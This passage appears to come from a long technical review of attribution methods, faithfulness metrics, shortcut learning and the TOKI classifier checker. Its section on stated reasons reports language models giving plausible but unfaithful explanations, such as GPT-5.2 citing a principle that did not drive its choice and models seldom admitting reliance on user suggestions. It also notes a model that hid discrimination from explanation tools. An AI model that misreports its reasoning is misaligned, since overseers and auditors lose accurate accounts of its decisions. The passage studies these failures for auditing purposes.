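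The fitted φᵢ are the explanation. Developers usually add a penalty in step 4 to keep most scores at zero. LIME only needs to query the classifier, but it generates the copies randomly, so a second run can give different scores.

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory on how to divide a joint payoff among players. Start from an empty text, add the words in some order, and note how much the output changes when word i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. If n is the number of words and S is any set of words that excludes i, then

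φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

If "Spielberg" is added before "wonderful", it raises the probability by 0.318, from 0.5 to 0.818. If it is added afterwards, it raises the probability by 0.193. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.255. Shapley values also have the completeness property, but calculating them exactly for a 20-word text takes about a million queries, one for each of the 2²⁰ subsets of words. KernelSHAP reduces the number of queries by sampling subsets. It runs the same regression as LIME, with a particular formula for π. If it used every subset, this regression would give the exact Shapley values.

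For the probability of "positive", the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Question | Access | wonderful | Spielberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | How far does the output fall without this word? | Queries | 0.107 | 0.193 |
| Gradient norm | How sensitive is the output to small shifts in this word's vector? | Internals | 0.070 | 0.105 |
| Gradient times input | How far would the output fall without this word at its present rate of change? | Internals | 0.070 | 0.105 |
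| Integrated gradients | What share of the change from the baseline is due to this word? | Internals | 0.170 | 0.254 |
| LIME | Which word weights best imitate the classifier on similar texts? | Queries | 0.107 to 0.169 | 0.193 to 0.255 |
| Shapley value | What does this word add on average, over all orders? | Queries | 0.169 | 0.255 |

LIME's scores depend on π, the weight given to each copy. Weighting all copies equally reproduces the Shapley values in this example, while weighting nearly complete copies much more heavily moves the scores closer to those of omission. All six methods rank "Spielberg" first, and none of them is wrong.

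### Words that act together

Single-word scores work less well for a classifier that reads words in context. Suppose one gives "good" a score of +1, gives "not" a score of 0, and gives the two together −1. Its score for "not good" is therefore −1. The methods divide that score up like this:

| | not | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Shapley value | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both rows would mislead an auditor. The omission scores make "good" seem to count against a review, though by itself it counts in favour. The Shapley values make "good" look irrelevant and "not" look negative, but "not a Danish film" would score 0. The classifier responds to "not" and "good" together, which a list of single-word scores cannot express.

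Omission also fails when a text contains two reasons that are each sufficient for the prediction. If a spam filter flags any message that contains "prize" or "winner", deleting just one of them from a message that contains both doesn't change the prediction, so each word gets a score of zero. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each. This error is more dangerous for an audit because omission can miss both shortcuts when they appear in the same text.

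One remedy is to score pairs of words. The interaction between "not" and "good" is the score of the pair, minus the score of each word alone, plus the score of the empty text, which here is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2. But a 20-word text has 190 pairs, and some interactions involve more than two words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, describes methods that score interactions between words or between whole phrases, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it.

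Another remedy is to score longer units of text. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested how much attributions helped a second language model predict how three small models would answer new questions about a passage. Naming the most influential sentence raised the second model's accuracy by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points, while naming the most influential word changed it by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. The task was question answering, where a sentence often contains the whole answer, so the gain may be smaller for a classifier that reacts to single words.

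### Rationales

A program can turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the highest-scoring words or the passage with the highest total score. With a limit of one word, the rationale for "a wonderful Spielberg film" is "Spielberg" if that word scores highest.

A developer can also build the classifier in two parts, where the first selects a passage and the second receives only that passage. The label then cannot depend on the omitted words, except through their influence on the selection. But this design does not show why the first part chose the passage, and the first part may have selected a word that encodes the label it has already predicted. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified and should not exempt the model from the usual tests.

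Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each word's vector draws on the others inside a model such as BERT. Many researchers have treated these weights as explanations, but quite different weights can produce nearly the same predictions. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) used attention this way for hate-speech classifiers and trained the models so that their attention matched passages people had marked as evidence. This training brings the highlighted words closer to what a reader would choose, but it may not bring them closer to what determines the label.

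### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of explanations that earlier work often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

For the toy classifier's answer to "a wonderful Spielberg film", an explanation that highlights only "wonderful" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights "Spielberg" is faithful but implausible. Auditors hope to find explanations like the second, because they expose a shortcut. But an implausible explanation is evidence against the classifier only if it is faithful, since otherwise the explanation itself may be at fault.

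The most dangerous explanations are plausible but unfaithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a related worry that programs which translate a model's internal states into fluent English can identify a state without describing what it does.

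Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They also argue that testing whether explanations improve people's decisions does not measure faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked.

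They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The most common measures of faithfulness delete words and query the classifier again. Let r be the words that an explanation picks out as important, and p the probability of the label that the classifier gave the full text x. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) sets out the standard definitions:

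comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important words ought to damage the prediction. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important words ought to support the prediction without the rest. For "a wonderful Spielberg film":

| Explanation r | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
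| Spielberg | 0.193 | 0.107 |
| wonderful | 0.107 | 0.193 |
| a, film | 0 | 0.424 |
| the whole text | 0.424 | 0 |

"Spielberg" scores better than "wonderful" on both measures, as it should. But an explanation that highlights everything gets the best possible values, as the last row shows, so comparisons are fair only between explanations of equal length. Researchers often average each measure over several lengths to avoid relying on one arbitrary length. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) also lists measures based on the predicted label, such as whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label and what fraction of the words must be removed before it changes.

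The main objection is that deletion produces texts unlike any in the training data. "A film" is hardly a review, and a longer text with ten words missing may not be grammatical English. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) points out that the probability may drop because the text is damaged, not because an important word is gone. The same objection applies to omission, LIME and Shapley values, which rely on the same sort of text. This weakness can also be exploited. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which a model discriminated on real inputs but not on the artificial ones that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so its explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

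Researchers have several replies, and each has its own cost:

- **Compare with random deletions.** If the loss of any three words does as much harm as the loss of the top three, the explanation has found nothing. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each measure by its value for a random baseline, so that only results above 1 count in a method's favour. This controls for ordinary damage but not for the possibility that losing a verb does more harm to a sentence than losing an adjective.
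- **Remove words only partly.** Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, blank out part of each word's vector, in proportion to its score, instead of deleting whole words. Later work has found these "soft" measures more robust, but a half-erased vector is not a natural input either.
- **Fill the gap with a likely word.** The result reads normally, but if the filler for "wonderful" is "superb", the praise is still there and the word seems unimportant.
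- **Retrain.** In the procedure known as ROAR (remove and retrain), a developer deletes the top-ranked words from every text, trains a new classifier on what remains, and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random deletions. Shortened texts are now normal for the model. This is expensive, and it tests a different model, which may have learned to use other words that the original ignored.

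Comparison with random deletions takes the least work of these checks and does not change the classifier, so there is little reason to omit it. A stronger check is to plant a shortcut in the training data and see whether the explanations reveal it, because the auditor then knows in advance what they should show.

### Reasons that language models state

A user who prompts a large language model to classify texts can ask it why it chose a label. The reply is easy to read, but *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the model generates it the same way as any other text, without access to a record of how it made the prediction. Tests therefore compare the stated reason with the model's behaviour.

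In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked two versions of Tulu 2, an open model based on Llama 2, to classify a text and then name the most important word. They replaced that word with a "redacted" marker and asked for the label again. The label changed in only 12% to 25% of cases, depending on the model and the task.

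Most of the labels did not depend on any single word. Doi and colleagues used omission to find the word whose loss most reduced the probability, and redacting it changed the label for about a third of a sample of tweets. Redacting the word the smaller model had named changed the label for roughly an eighth. The models should be judged against the third that omission achieved. They did miss influential words, but the raw figure makes the shortfall look much larger than it was. After the smaller model was fine-tuned on the words found by omission, redacting the word it named changed the label for 30% of tweets, up from 12%, although the rate on news topics fell from 25% to 20%.

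A different test requires the model to make a small edit to a text that would change the model's own label. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to ten Llama and Qwen models of between 1 billion and more than 70 billion parameters, using film reviews and pairs of sentences. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the prompt told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, the explanations became more plausible, because the edits fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence, but less faithful, because the edits were less likely to change the label.

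However, passing this test is only weak evidence about whether a classifier relies on shortcuts. A person who had never seen the model could suggest replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", and that edit will change the prediction of almost any competent classifier, including one that also relies on the director's name.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether stated reasons help to predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar description in which one or two details differed, first without its explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

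gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanations seem to contain some information that other models lack.

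But 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the principle, though plausible, had not governed its choice.

Models are worse at reporting an influence when they have no good reason to follow it. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models factual questions along with an answer suggested by the user. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in four attempts without it. The model then had to say what it had relied on. Nine models reported relying on an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5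 mini did so in 71%, but it also reported relying on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Each model's accuracy on influential suggestions, averaged with its accuracy on uninfluential ones, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50.

Training also helps. Zhou and colleagues took answers from four open models, corrected each answer's final statement of what it had relied on, and fine-tuned the models on their own corrected answers. Accuracy rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. A model trained instead to report the influence in its step-by-step reasoning scored 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part a user is most likely to read.

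Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can still be informative. In Hong and Roth's experiment, it improved predictions of a model's answers by 18 to 24 points, whereas explanations written after the answer improved them by only 3 to 4. Reasoning from one Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2, so much of the information was about the passage rather than the model.

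These results conflict less than they seem to. Mayne and colleagues varied details that bear on the question, such as a patient's age, and the sensible criteria a model describes will often be the ones it uses. Zhou and colleagues varied a cue that should not have mattered, which is closer to what an auditor looking for a shortcut would test. Their task was question answering, so the exact rates may not carry over to classification. Still, a stated reason that omits the director's name is poor evidence that the name did not affect the prediction.

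*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes a test that applies directly to classifiers. The test inserts a word into the text, and if the label changes but the model's explanation does not mention the word, the explanation counts as unfaithful. A model could pass by mentioning every word in the text, so a later version of the test measures whether explanations mention words more often when those words have a larger effect on the prediction.

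### What an auditor should report

In the toy example, "Spielberg" contributed 1.5, 0.255, 0.193 or 0.105, depending on the output explained and the method. The baseline matters just as much: if integrated gradients starts from "a wonderful film" instead of an empty text, "Spielberg" gets 0.193 and "wonderful" gets 0, because only the name differs from the baseline. None of these figures is wrong, but a reader needs to know the output, method and baseline to interpret them.

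Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for this reason. The entries below are for an imaginary audit of a film-review classifier with LIME:

| Item | Example of an entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Fine-tuned BERT; probability of "positive" |
| Units and display | Whole words; signed scores, ten largest shown |
| Baseline | Text with every word masked |
| Meaning of absence | Mask marker in place of the word |
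| Sampling design | Random sets of masked words; copies weighted by similarity |
| Mathematical guarantees | None that scores sum to the change in probability |
| Sample count and randomness | 5,000 copies; ten runs, with the spread of each score |
| Sanity check | Scores change when the model's weights are randomised |
| Faithfulness and stability | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency against random words; change in scores after small edits |
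| Known weaknesses | Masked texts are unnatural; interactions are missed |

The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. An auditor with little space should report at least the method, the baseline, the sample count and the output explained. Without these details, readers can't tell what a disagreement between two explanations means. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. They argue that such a disagreement reveals something about the classifier only if the methods share the same choices. Otherwise, the methods may have measured different things.

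When the classifier is a prompted language model, the auditor also has to say whether the explained output is the probability of the word "positive" or that probability rescaled against "negative", and whether the scored units include the prompt's instructions. If a service returns only a label, gradients are unavailable and omission can show only whether deleting a word changes the answer. LIME can still fit its linear model to labels coded as ones and zeros, but it will usually need more copies of the text to produce stable scores.

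## Correct and robust predictions made for the wrong reasons

The best-known case of an explanation exposing a bad text classifier comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The classifier was trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94.0% of the held-out posts right. But the top words in LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the headers that newsgroup software adds to each message. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. When the headers were removed, the classifier relied instead on the names of people who posted often.

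To test the classifier on other text, the researchers collected 819 web pages for each class. It labelled 57.3% of them correctly, against 50% for guessing. They also trained a second classifier after removing many of the misleading words by hand. It scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse of the two. People recruited online, who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better one from explanations of a few posts. In another experiment, similar participants marked words for deletion over three rounds. This took about eleven minutes and produced a classifier that did much better on the web pages.

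Besides the misleading words, other differences between posts and web pages probably contributed to the drop, since the cleaned classifier still lost almost 20 points between them, compared with 37 for the original. The audit was also easy because "Host" is plainly irrelevant to arguments about God. It included no adversarial test, and an attack limited to synonyms might have missed the fault because "Re" has no synonym that belongs in a message header.

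### Four kinds of correct prediction

A correct prediction can be robust or not, and its grounds can be valid or not. The toy classifier can produce all four combinations. The table below gives the scores before and after replacing "wonderful" with "superb", the only permitted change. A reader would call all four reviews favourable.

| | Rests on words of opinion | Leans on the director's name |
|---|---|---|
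| **Label survives the swap** | "a wonderful film": 1.0 → 0.2 | "a wonderful Spielberg film": 2.5 → 1.7 |
| **Label changes** | "a wonderful if slow film": 0.2 → −0.6 | "a wonderful Spielberg film, never slow or dull": 0.7 → −0.1 |

The longest review is brittle because the classifier ignores "never" and subtracts 1.8 for "slow" and "dull". Without the name, the review would score −0.8, so the classifier would misclassify it even before the swap.

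A developer who ran only the synonym test would approve the prediction for "a wonderful Spielberg film", even though the name supplies 60% of its score. An auditor who looked only at explanations would approve the prediction for "a wonderful if slow film" and miss that replacing one word with a synonym changes it.

A shortcut can even make a prediction more robust. Adding the name to the brittle review gives "a wonderful if slow Spielberg film", which scores 1.7 before the swap and 0.9 after it. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) found a similar effect in a simple mathematical model and in image classifiers, which relied more on backgrounds after adversarial training. An attacker with a fixed budget does less damage to a model that spreads its reliance over many features, so adversarial training can push a model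 towards features that merely accompany the label. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) showed with simulated data that training on perturbed examples can also reduce reliance on a shortcut, for instance when the shortcut is only moderately reliable and the attacker can shift every feature by the same amount. Neither paper tested text.

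A shortcut can also survive synonym swaps if it consists of a set of synonyms. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted such a shortcut by inserting "honestly", "frankly speaking" or one of 13 similar phrases into short comments labelled by emotion. They added a phrase to every comment labelled excitement, some labelled amusement or joy, and none labelled neutral. BERT was 91.0% accurate on test comments that followed this pattern and 50.2% accurate on comments that reversed it. An attack that replaced "honestly" with "frankly speaking" would have left the shortcut in place.

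### A review that survived synonym attacks

Tung and colleagues use the Amazon review described earlier to argue that a prediction's robustness is separate from whether it rests on good grounds. The review's label changed from negative to positive when they removed some of the words that LIME had ranked highly. It stayed negative when they attacked the review with TextAttack, a toolkit that implements published attacks, and when they replaced ten words by hand with synonyms from WordNet. They conclude that robustness testing could not find the fault, but inspecting the explanation could.

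The hand-written version complicates this account. It replaced four of the words LIME ranked highly: "back" became "end", "anything" became "whatsoever", "through" became "by" and "the" became "this". If the label had depended on those exact words, replacing them should have done about as much harm as deleting them. The replacements may have similar vectors, in which case the classifier relied on something broader than the words LIME listed, much as BERT learned to rely on any phrase meaning "honestly". Alternatively, the deletions may have changed the label partly by damaging the sentences.

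The insertion test described earlier favours the first explanation, because adding three of these words to a favourable review made the classifier label it negative even though all the praise was still there. Damage to the wording could also have contributed, but it would not explain why words LIME had associated with the negative class pushed the prediction towards negative.

The automatic attacks may have missed a synonym that would have changed the label, and some of the hand-picked synonyms were poor, such as "obtuse" for "slow" and "me" for "I". If anything, the poor synonyms make the unchanged label more impressive, because they degraded the text more than the test required.

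### Whether deleting a word counts as an attack

Deleting and inserting words are themselves ways of perturbing a text. The Amazon review therefore counts as robust or not depending on which changes the definition permits. *S-GBT* (2026), which proposes a way to certify classifiers, permits only synonyms. Each word may stay or give way to one of its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. As far as the tests show, the review passes. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, permit up to r edits of any kind:

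f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that r or fewer deletions, insertions or substitutions can produce from x.

The review fails if r is at least the number of words that Tung and colleagues deleted. The example therefore shows that synonym robustness, though not necessarily every kind of robustness, differs from having good grounds.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, treat reliance on a spurious correlation as a failure of one kind of robustness. They call a model counterfactually invariant if changing irrelevant parts of the input does not change its predictions. On this view, an auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on a director's name should change the name and check whether the prediction changes.

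If S(x) contains every change to the irrelevant parts of a text, a label that depends on one of those parts is, by definition, not robust. Ribeiro and colleagues used a similar rule in one simulation to check judgements based on explanations. They marked a random quarter of the words as untrustworthy, deleted them from each test review, and called a prediction untrustworthy if the deletion changed it.

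The rule would still pass "a wonderful Spielberg film", because the review scores 1.0 without the name and "wonderful" alone is enough to keep it positive. The probability of "positive" falls from 0.92 to 0.73, so a test that compared probabilities would detect the reliance on the name. Whether that reliance counts as a fault depends on what the auditor wants to know. The name causes no error in this review, but its weight would make the classifier mislabel "a dull Spielberg film".

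The opposite mismatch occurs when a prediction has valid grounds but isn't robust. For example, the classifier labels "A wonderful if slow film" based on the right words, but the label changes when "superb" replaces "wonderful". Broadening the definition of robustness to cover more kinds of change doesn't remove such cases and may add more.

Testing a classifier with edits can also report a failure when the classifier is behaving correctly. Deleting "wonderful" from "a wonderful film" leaves "a film", and a good classifier should become unsure. Someone has to decide which words, such as "Spielberg", are irrelevant to the label, because this can't be determined by counting edits. In the Amazon case, LIME supplied the candidate words and the researchers judged their relevance themselves. *UNMASK* (2026) instead has a language model propose candidate patterns before testing them with edits.

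Tung and colleagues are therefore right that the two properties differ, but their example supports a narrower claim than they make. An explanation can reveal a harmful edit that a synonym attack would never produce, but once someone makes that edit, the result is an ordinary robustness failure.

### How TOKI judges a prediction

Reading explanations one at a time takes too long for a classifier that handles thousands of texts. TOKI, the program that Tung and colleagues built to replace the human reader, tests whether the words behind a correct prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. It first compiles a list of keywords for each class:

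1. **Explain the training predictions.** TOKI runs an attribution method, such as LIME, on every training text that the classifier labels correctly.
2. **Pool the words.** For each class, it collects the words that contributed to predictions of that class and averages each word's score.
3. **Cluster them.** It converts the words to vectors and groups those that lie close together.
4. **Select clusters near the class name.** If the average vector of a cluster is similar enough to the vector of the class name, every word in the cluster becomes a keyword. The other words in the pool become non-keywords.

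The clusters are meant to capture indirect relations between words. "Extension" may not seem close to "computer", but it is close to "file", which is close to "computer". If "extension" and "file" fall into one cluster, both can become keywords for a class about computers.

TOKI automatically sets the cut-off for "similar enough" at the value that best separates about 32,000 pairs of synonyms from as many random pairs. The developers have to choose how tightly to cluster the words. If the clusters are too loose, every word becomes a keyword and TOKI approves nearly everything.

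To judge a new prediction, TOKI explains it with the same attribution method and finds the most similar pooled word for each contributing word. The contributing word counts as related if that pooled word is a keyword. TOKI then compares two totals:

related total = sum of the scores of the related words

unrelated total = sum of the scores of the unrelated words.

The prediction is trustworthy, in Tung and colleagues' sense, if the related total is at least as large as the unrelated one. For "a wonderful Spielberg film", "wonderful" should be a keyword for "positive", but "Spielberg" should not. The related total is then 1.0 and the unrelated total is 1.5, so TOKI rejects the prediction, although Ribeiro and colleagues' deletion rule would accept it.

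Word vectors reflect the biases of the texts they were trained on, so TOKI uses several sets of vectors and takes a vote. Voting reduces the influence of any one set, but it does not remove an error that all the sets share. For instance, a hate-speech classifier may treat the name of a religious group by itself as evidence of hatred. If such names often occur in writing about hatred, their vectors could lie close to that of the class name in every set, and TOKI would count the shortcut as a valid reason.

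### An earlier attempt that failed

*Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes TOWER, a predecessor of TOKI by some of the same researchers. TOWER is simpler because it compares each important word directly with the class name, without clusters. Both papers present their program as the first of its kind, but TOWER came earlier.

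The developers tuned TOWER on about 1,600 classifiers, many of them trained on deliberately spoiled data. In one method, they chose a random sentence for each class and appended it to that class's texts, which gave the classifier a perfect shortcut. As they spoiled more of the training texts this way, TOWER approved fewer predictions, as it should.

TOWER did badly on ordinary classifiers. Three of the researchers labelled explanations of predictions by popular pretrained models. Of the 328 labelled examples left after exclusions, they judged only 21 untrustworthy. TOWER found about half of these, but only 14% of the predictions it flagged were untrustworthy.

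Vague class names contributed to the problem. Of 63 clear-cut errors, 32 came from reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and few words of praise lie close to the word "positive". Cho and colleagues also suspect that planted noise does not represent the faults of real models well. A checker that works on planted shortcuts can therefore be of little use on deployed classifiers.

### TOKI against human judgement

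To test TOKI, Tung and colleagues assembled 8,086 correct predictions with a human-derived verdict on each. The verdicts come from five collections, and the methods behind them vary:

- For 358 film reviews and newsgroup posts, crowdworkers saw the text with its most important words highlighted and guessed the classifier's answer. A confident correct guess made the prediction trustworthy. A confident wrong guess, or a hesitant correct one, made it untrustworthy.
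- For 1,945 posts about mental health (CAMS) and 3,306 posts from a hate-speech collection (HateXplain), people had already marked the passages that justified the label. A prediction counted as trustworthy if at least half of the words in the model's explanation fell inside those passages.
- For 2,232 software issue reports (Issues), researchers had scored whether the important words were related to the class and unambiguous.
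- For 245 predictions on six further datasets, people judged trustworthiness more directly.

All these verdicts measure whether the highlighted words look like good reasons (plausibility), and none tests whether the classifier used them. If LIME wrongly highlights "the" in a prediction that rested on "slow", people will reject the prediction and TOKI will agree with them, but both will be wrong about the classifier. The overlap rule used for CAMS and HateXplain, which supply 65% of the benchmark, is also flawed because if an explanation lists ten words and the marked passage has only four, the overlap cannot exceed 40%, however sensible the classifier's reasons.

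The comparison method, or baseline, trusts a prediction if the classifier's confidence is high enough, with a threshold of 0.9. Two measures are useful here. Specificity is the share of untrustworthy predictions that a method catches. Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that it accepts. The G-mean combines them:

G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity).

A method that approves everything has a specificity of zero and so a G-mean of zero, while tossing a coin gives about 0.5. With LIME as its attribution method, TOKI did better than the baseline on both measures:

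| Predictions | Specificity, TOKI | Specificity, confidence | G-mean, TOKI | G-mean, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 0.638 | 0.340 | 0.789 | 0.533 |
| CAMS | 0.775 | 0.732 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| HateXplain | 0.661 | 0.605 | 0.797 | 0.624 |
| Six further datasets | 0.737 | 0.105 | 0.831 | 0.312 |

The largest gap, in the last row, is based on only 19 untrustworthy predictions out of 245. TOKI flagged 14 of them and the baseline flagged 2. TOKI also flagged 14 trustworthy predictions, so half of its flags were wrong. Such flags may be acceptable if a person reviews them, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting predictions automatically.

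The clustering makes a large difference. Without it, TOKI's G-mean fell to 0.44 or lower on every collection in the table, because TOKI rejected most of the trustworthy predictions. On HateXplain, it accepted only 1.4% of them. This failure looks much like TOWER's.

TOKI's G-mean and running time depend on the attribution method. On HateXplain, replacing LIME with word omission lowered the G-mean from 0.797 to 0.697 but cut the running time from about 129 hours to 82 minutes. Tung and colleagues call TOKI lightweight and suggest using it to monitor classifiers in operation. But with LIME, it took more than two minutes per prediction on HateXplain, which is too slow for most services that label texts as they arrive.

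### The claim of 142% higher accuracy

The abstract reports that TOKI achieves "142% higher accuracy" than the confidence baseline. This cannot be right if "accuracy" has its usual meaning. A figure 142% higher than the baseline is 2.42 times the baseline, and accuracy cannot exceed 1, so the baseline would have to be below 0.42. The paper's own results put it well above that. The table below adds a third method, which calls every prediction trustworthy:

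| Predictions | Everything trustworthy | Confidence | TOKI | TOKI ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 0.869 | 0.771 | 0.930 | 1.21 |
| CAMS | 0.620 | 0.615 | 0.878 | 1.43 |
| HateXplain | 0.908 | 0.640 | 0.933 | 1.46 |
| Six further datasets | 0.922 | 0.861 | 0.922 | 1.07 |

The best ratio is about 1.46, an improvement of 46%. The 142% figure may be a mistake for "about 142% of the baseline", which would roughly fit the result on CAMS. Tung and colleagues gave the same figure in the conference listing for a benchmark of about 6,000 predictions, so enlarging the benchmark does not explain the discrepancy.

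The second column shows a more serious problem with accuracy as a measure. Calling every prediction trustworthy beats the confidence baseline on all four collections, ties with TOKI on the last, and would beat TOKI on Issues. Only 45 of the 2,232 Issues predictions are untrustworthy, so calling them all trustworthy would score 0.98, compared with 0.958 for TOKI, while catching none of the 45. When nearly all predictions are trustworthy, accuracy mostly measures how rarely a method raises false alarms, so an auditor should judge TOKI by its specificity and G-mean instead. TOKI clearly improves on the confidence baseline on those measures.

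### Why confidence is a poor guide

The benchmark supports the claim that a classifier's confidence is weak evidence that it has good grounds for a prediction. In the four collections other than Issues, between 6% and 29% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8 were untrustworthy, compared with 8% to 38% of all predictions. Highly confident predictions were somewhat more likely to be trustworthy, but no confidence threshold separated trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions well. Raising the threshold rejected more of the untrustworthy predictions but also more of the trustworthy ones.

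A classifier's confidence can be accurate without indicating whether its predictions rest on good reasons. Researchers call a classifier well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. If "Spielberg" predicts a favourable review 95% of the time, a classifier that relies only on the name and reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated until that pattern changes.

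In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) make the stronger claim that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned five language models on eight classification tasks. On AG News, all five had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only 0.01, yet over 92% of their predictions involved a shortcut, as the paper defines it.

Two things weaken the claim that good calibration is a warning sign. First, the researchers counted a word as a shortcut if it was among the three most important in a prediction and also strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. By that rule "awesome" is a shortcut to "positive", though it is an excellent reason for the label. Second, the pattern doesn't hold on every task. On a task about grammatical sentences, BERT had both the most shortcuts and the best calibration. But on a task that sorts questions by type,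 it had the most shortcuts and by far the worst calibration, with a gap of 0.39. The results show only that a classifier can be well calibrated while relying heavily on a few predictive words.

### An attack guided by explanations

If a classifier relies on bad reasons, an attacker who knows them should be able to exploit them. Tung and colleagues tested this by building an attack from TOKI's word lists and comparing it with A2T, an existing synonym attack. Both attacks choose which words to change by their gradients and apply the same checks on part of speech and sentence similarity. They differ in how they choose replacements. A2T takes synonyms from a set of word vectors. The TOKI-guided attack follows two rules:

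- If the word is related to the predicted class, replace it with a similar keyword that has a low average score.
- If it is unrelated, replace it with a similar non-keyword that has a high average score for another class.

The guided attack succeeded more often than A2T on Amazon reviews (36.2% against 18.7%) and changed fewer words on average (6.0 against 7.3). It also succeeded more often on short film reviews (50.0% against 33.4%) and on longer ones from IMDB (80.0% against 65.0%). The advantage was smaller on AG News (19.2% against 15.1%) and almost disappeared on the simpler neural networks that classified newsgroup posts (45.8% against 45.6%).

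The first rule exploits uneven weights among good grounds, as replacing "wonderful" with "superb" does in the toy classifier. It therefore doesn't show the harm that bad grounds can do, although the researchers present these results as evidence of that harm. In one of their examples, a reviewer calls a film's message "banal". A2T changed four words without success, while the guided attack replaced "banal" with "insipid" and changed the label from negative to positive. Both words are good reasons for a negative label, but the classifier gave too little weight to "insipid", which is brittleness rather than reliance on a shortcut.

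Only the second rule targets shortcuts, and the published success rates combine the two. Running each rule separately would show how much of the advantage comes from the classifier's reliance on shortcuts. The guided attack also starts with more information than A2T, because it uses explanations of the classifier's predictions for its whole training set. The researchers used automatic similarity scores to measure how well the rewrites preserved meaning, but these scores were too high for many of TextFooler's substitutions. One of the new rewrites replaces "depression" with "stressors" in a post about mental health, which changes what the writer is describing.

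## Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

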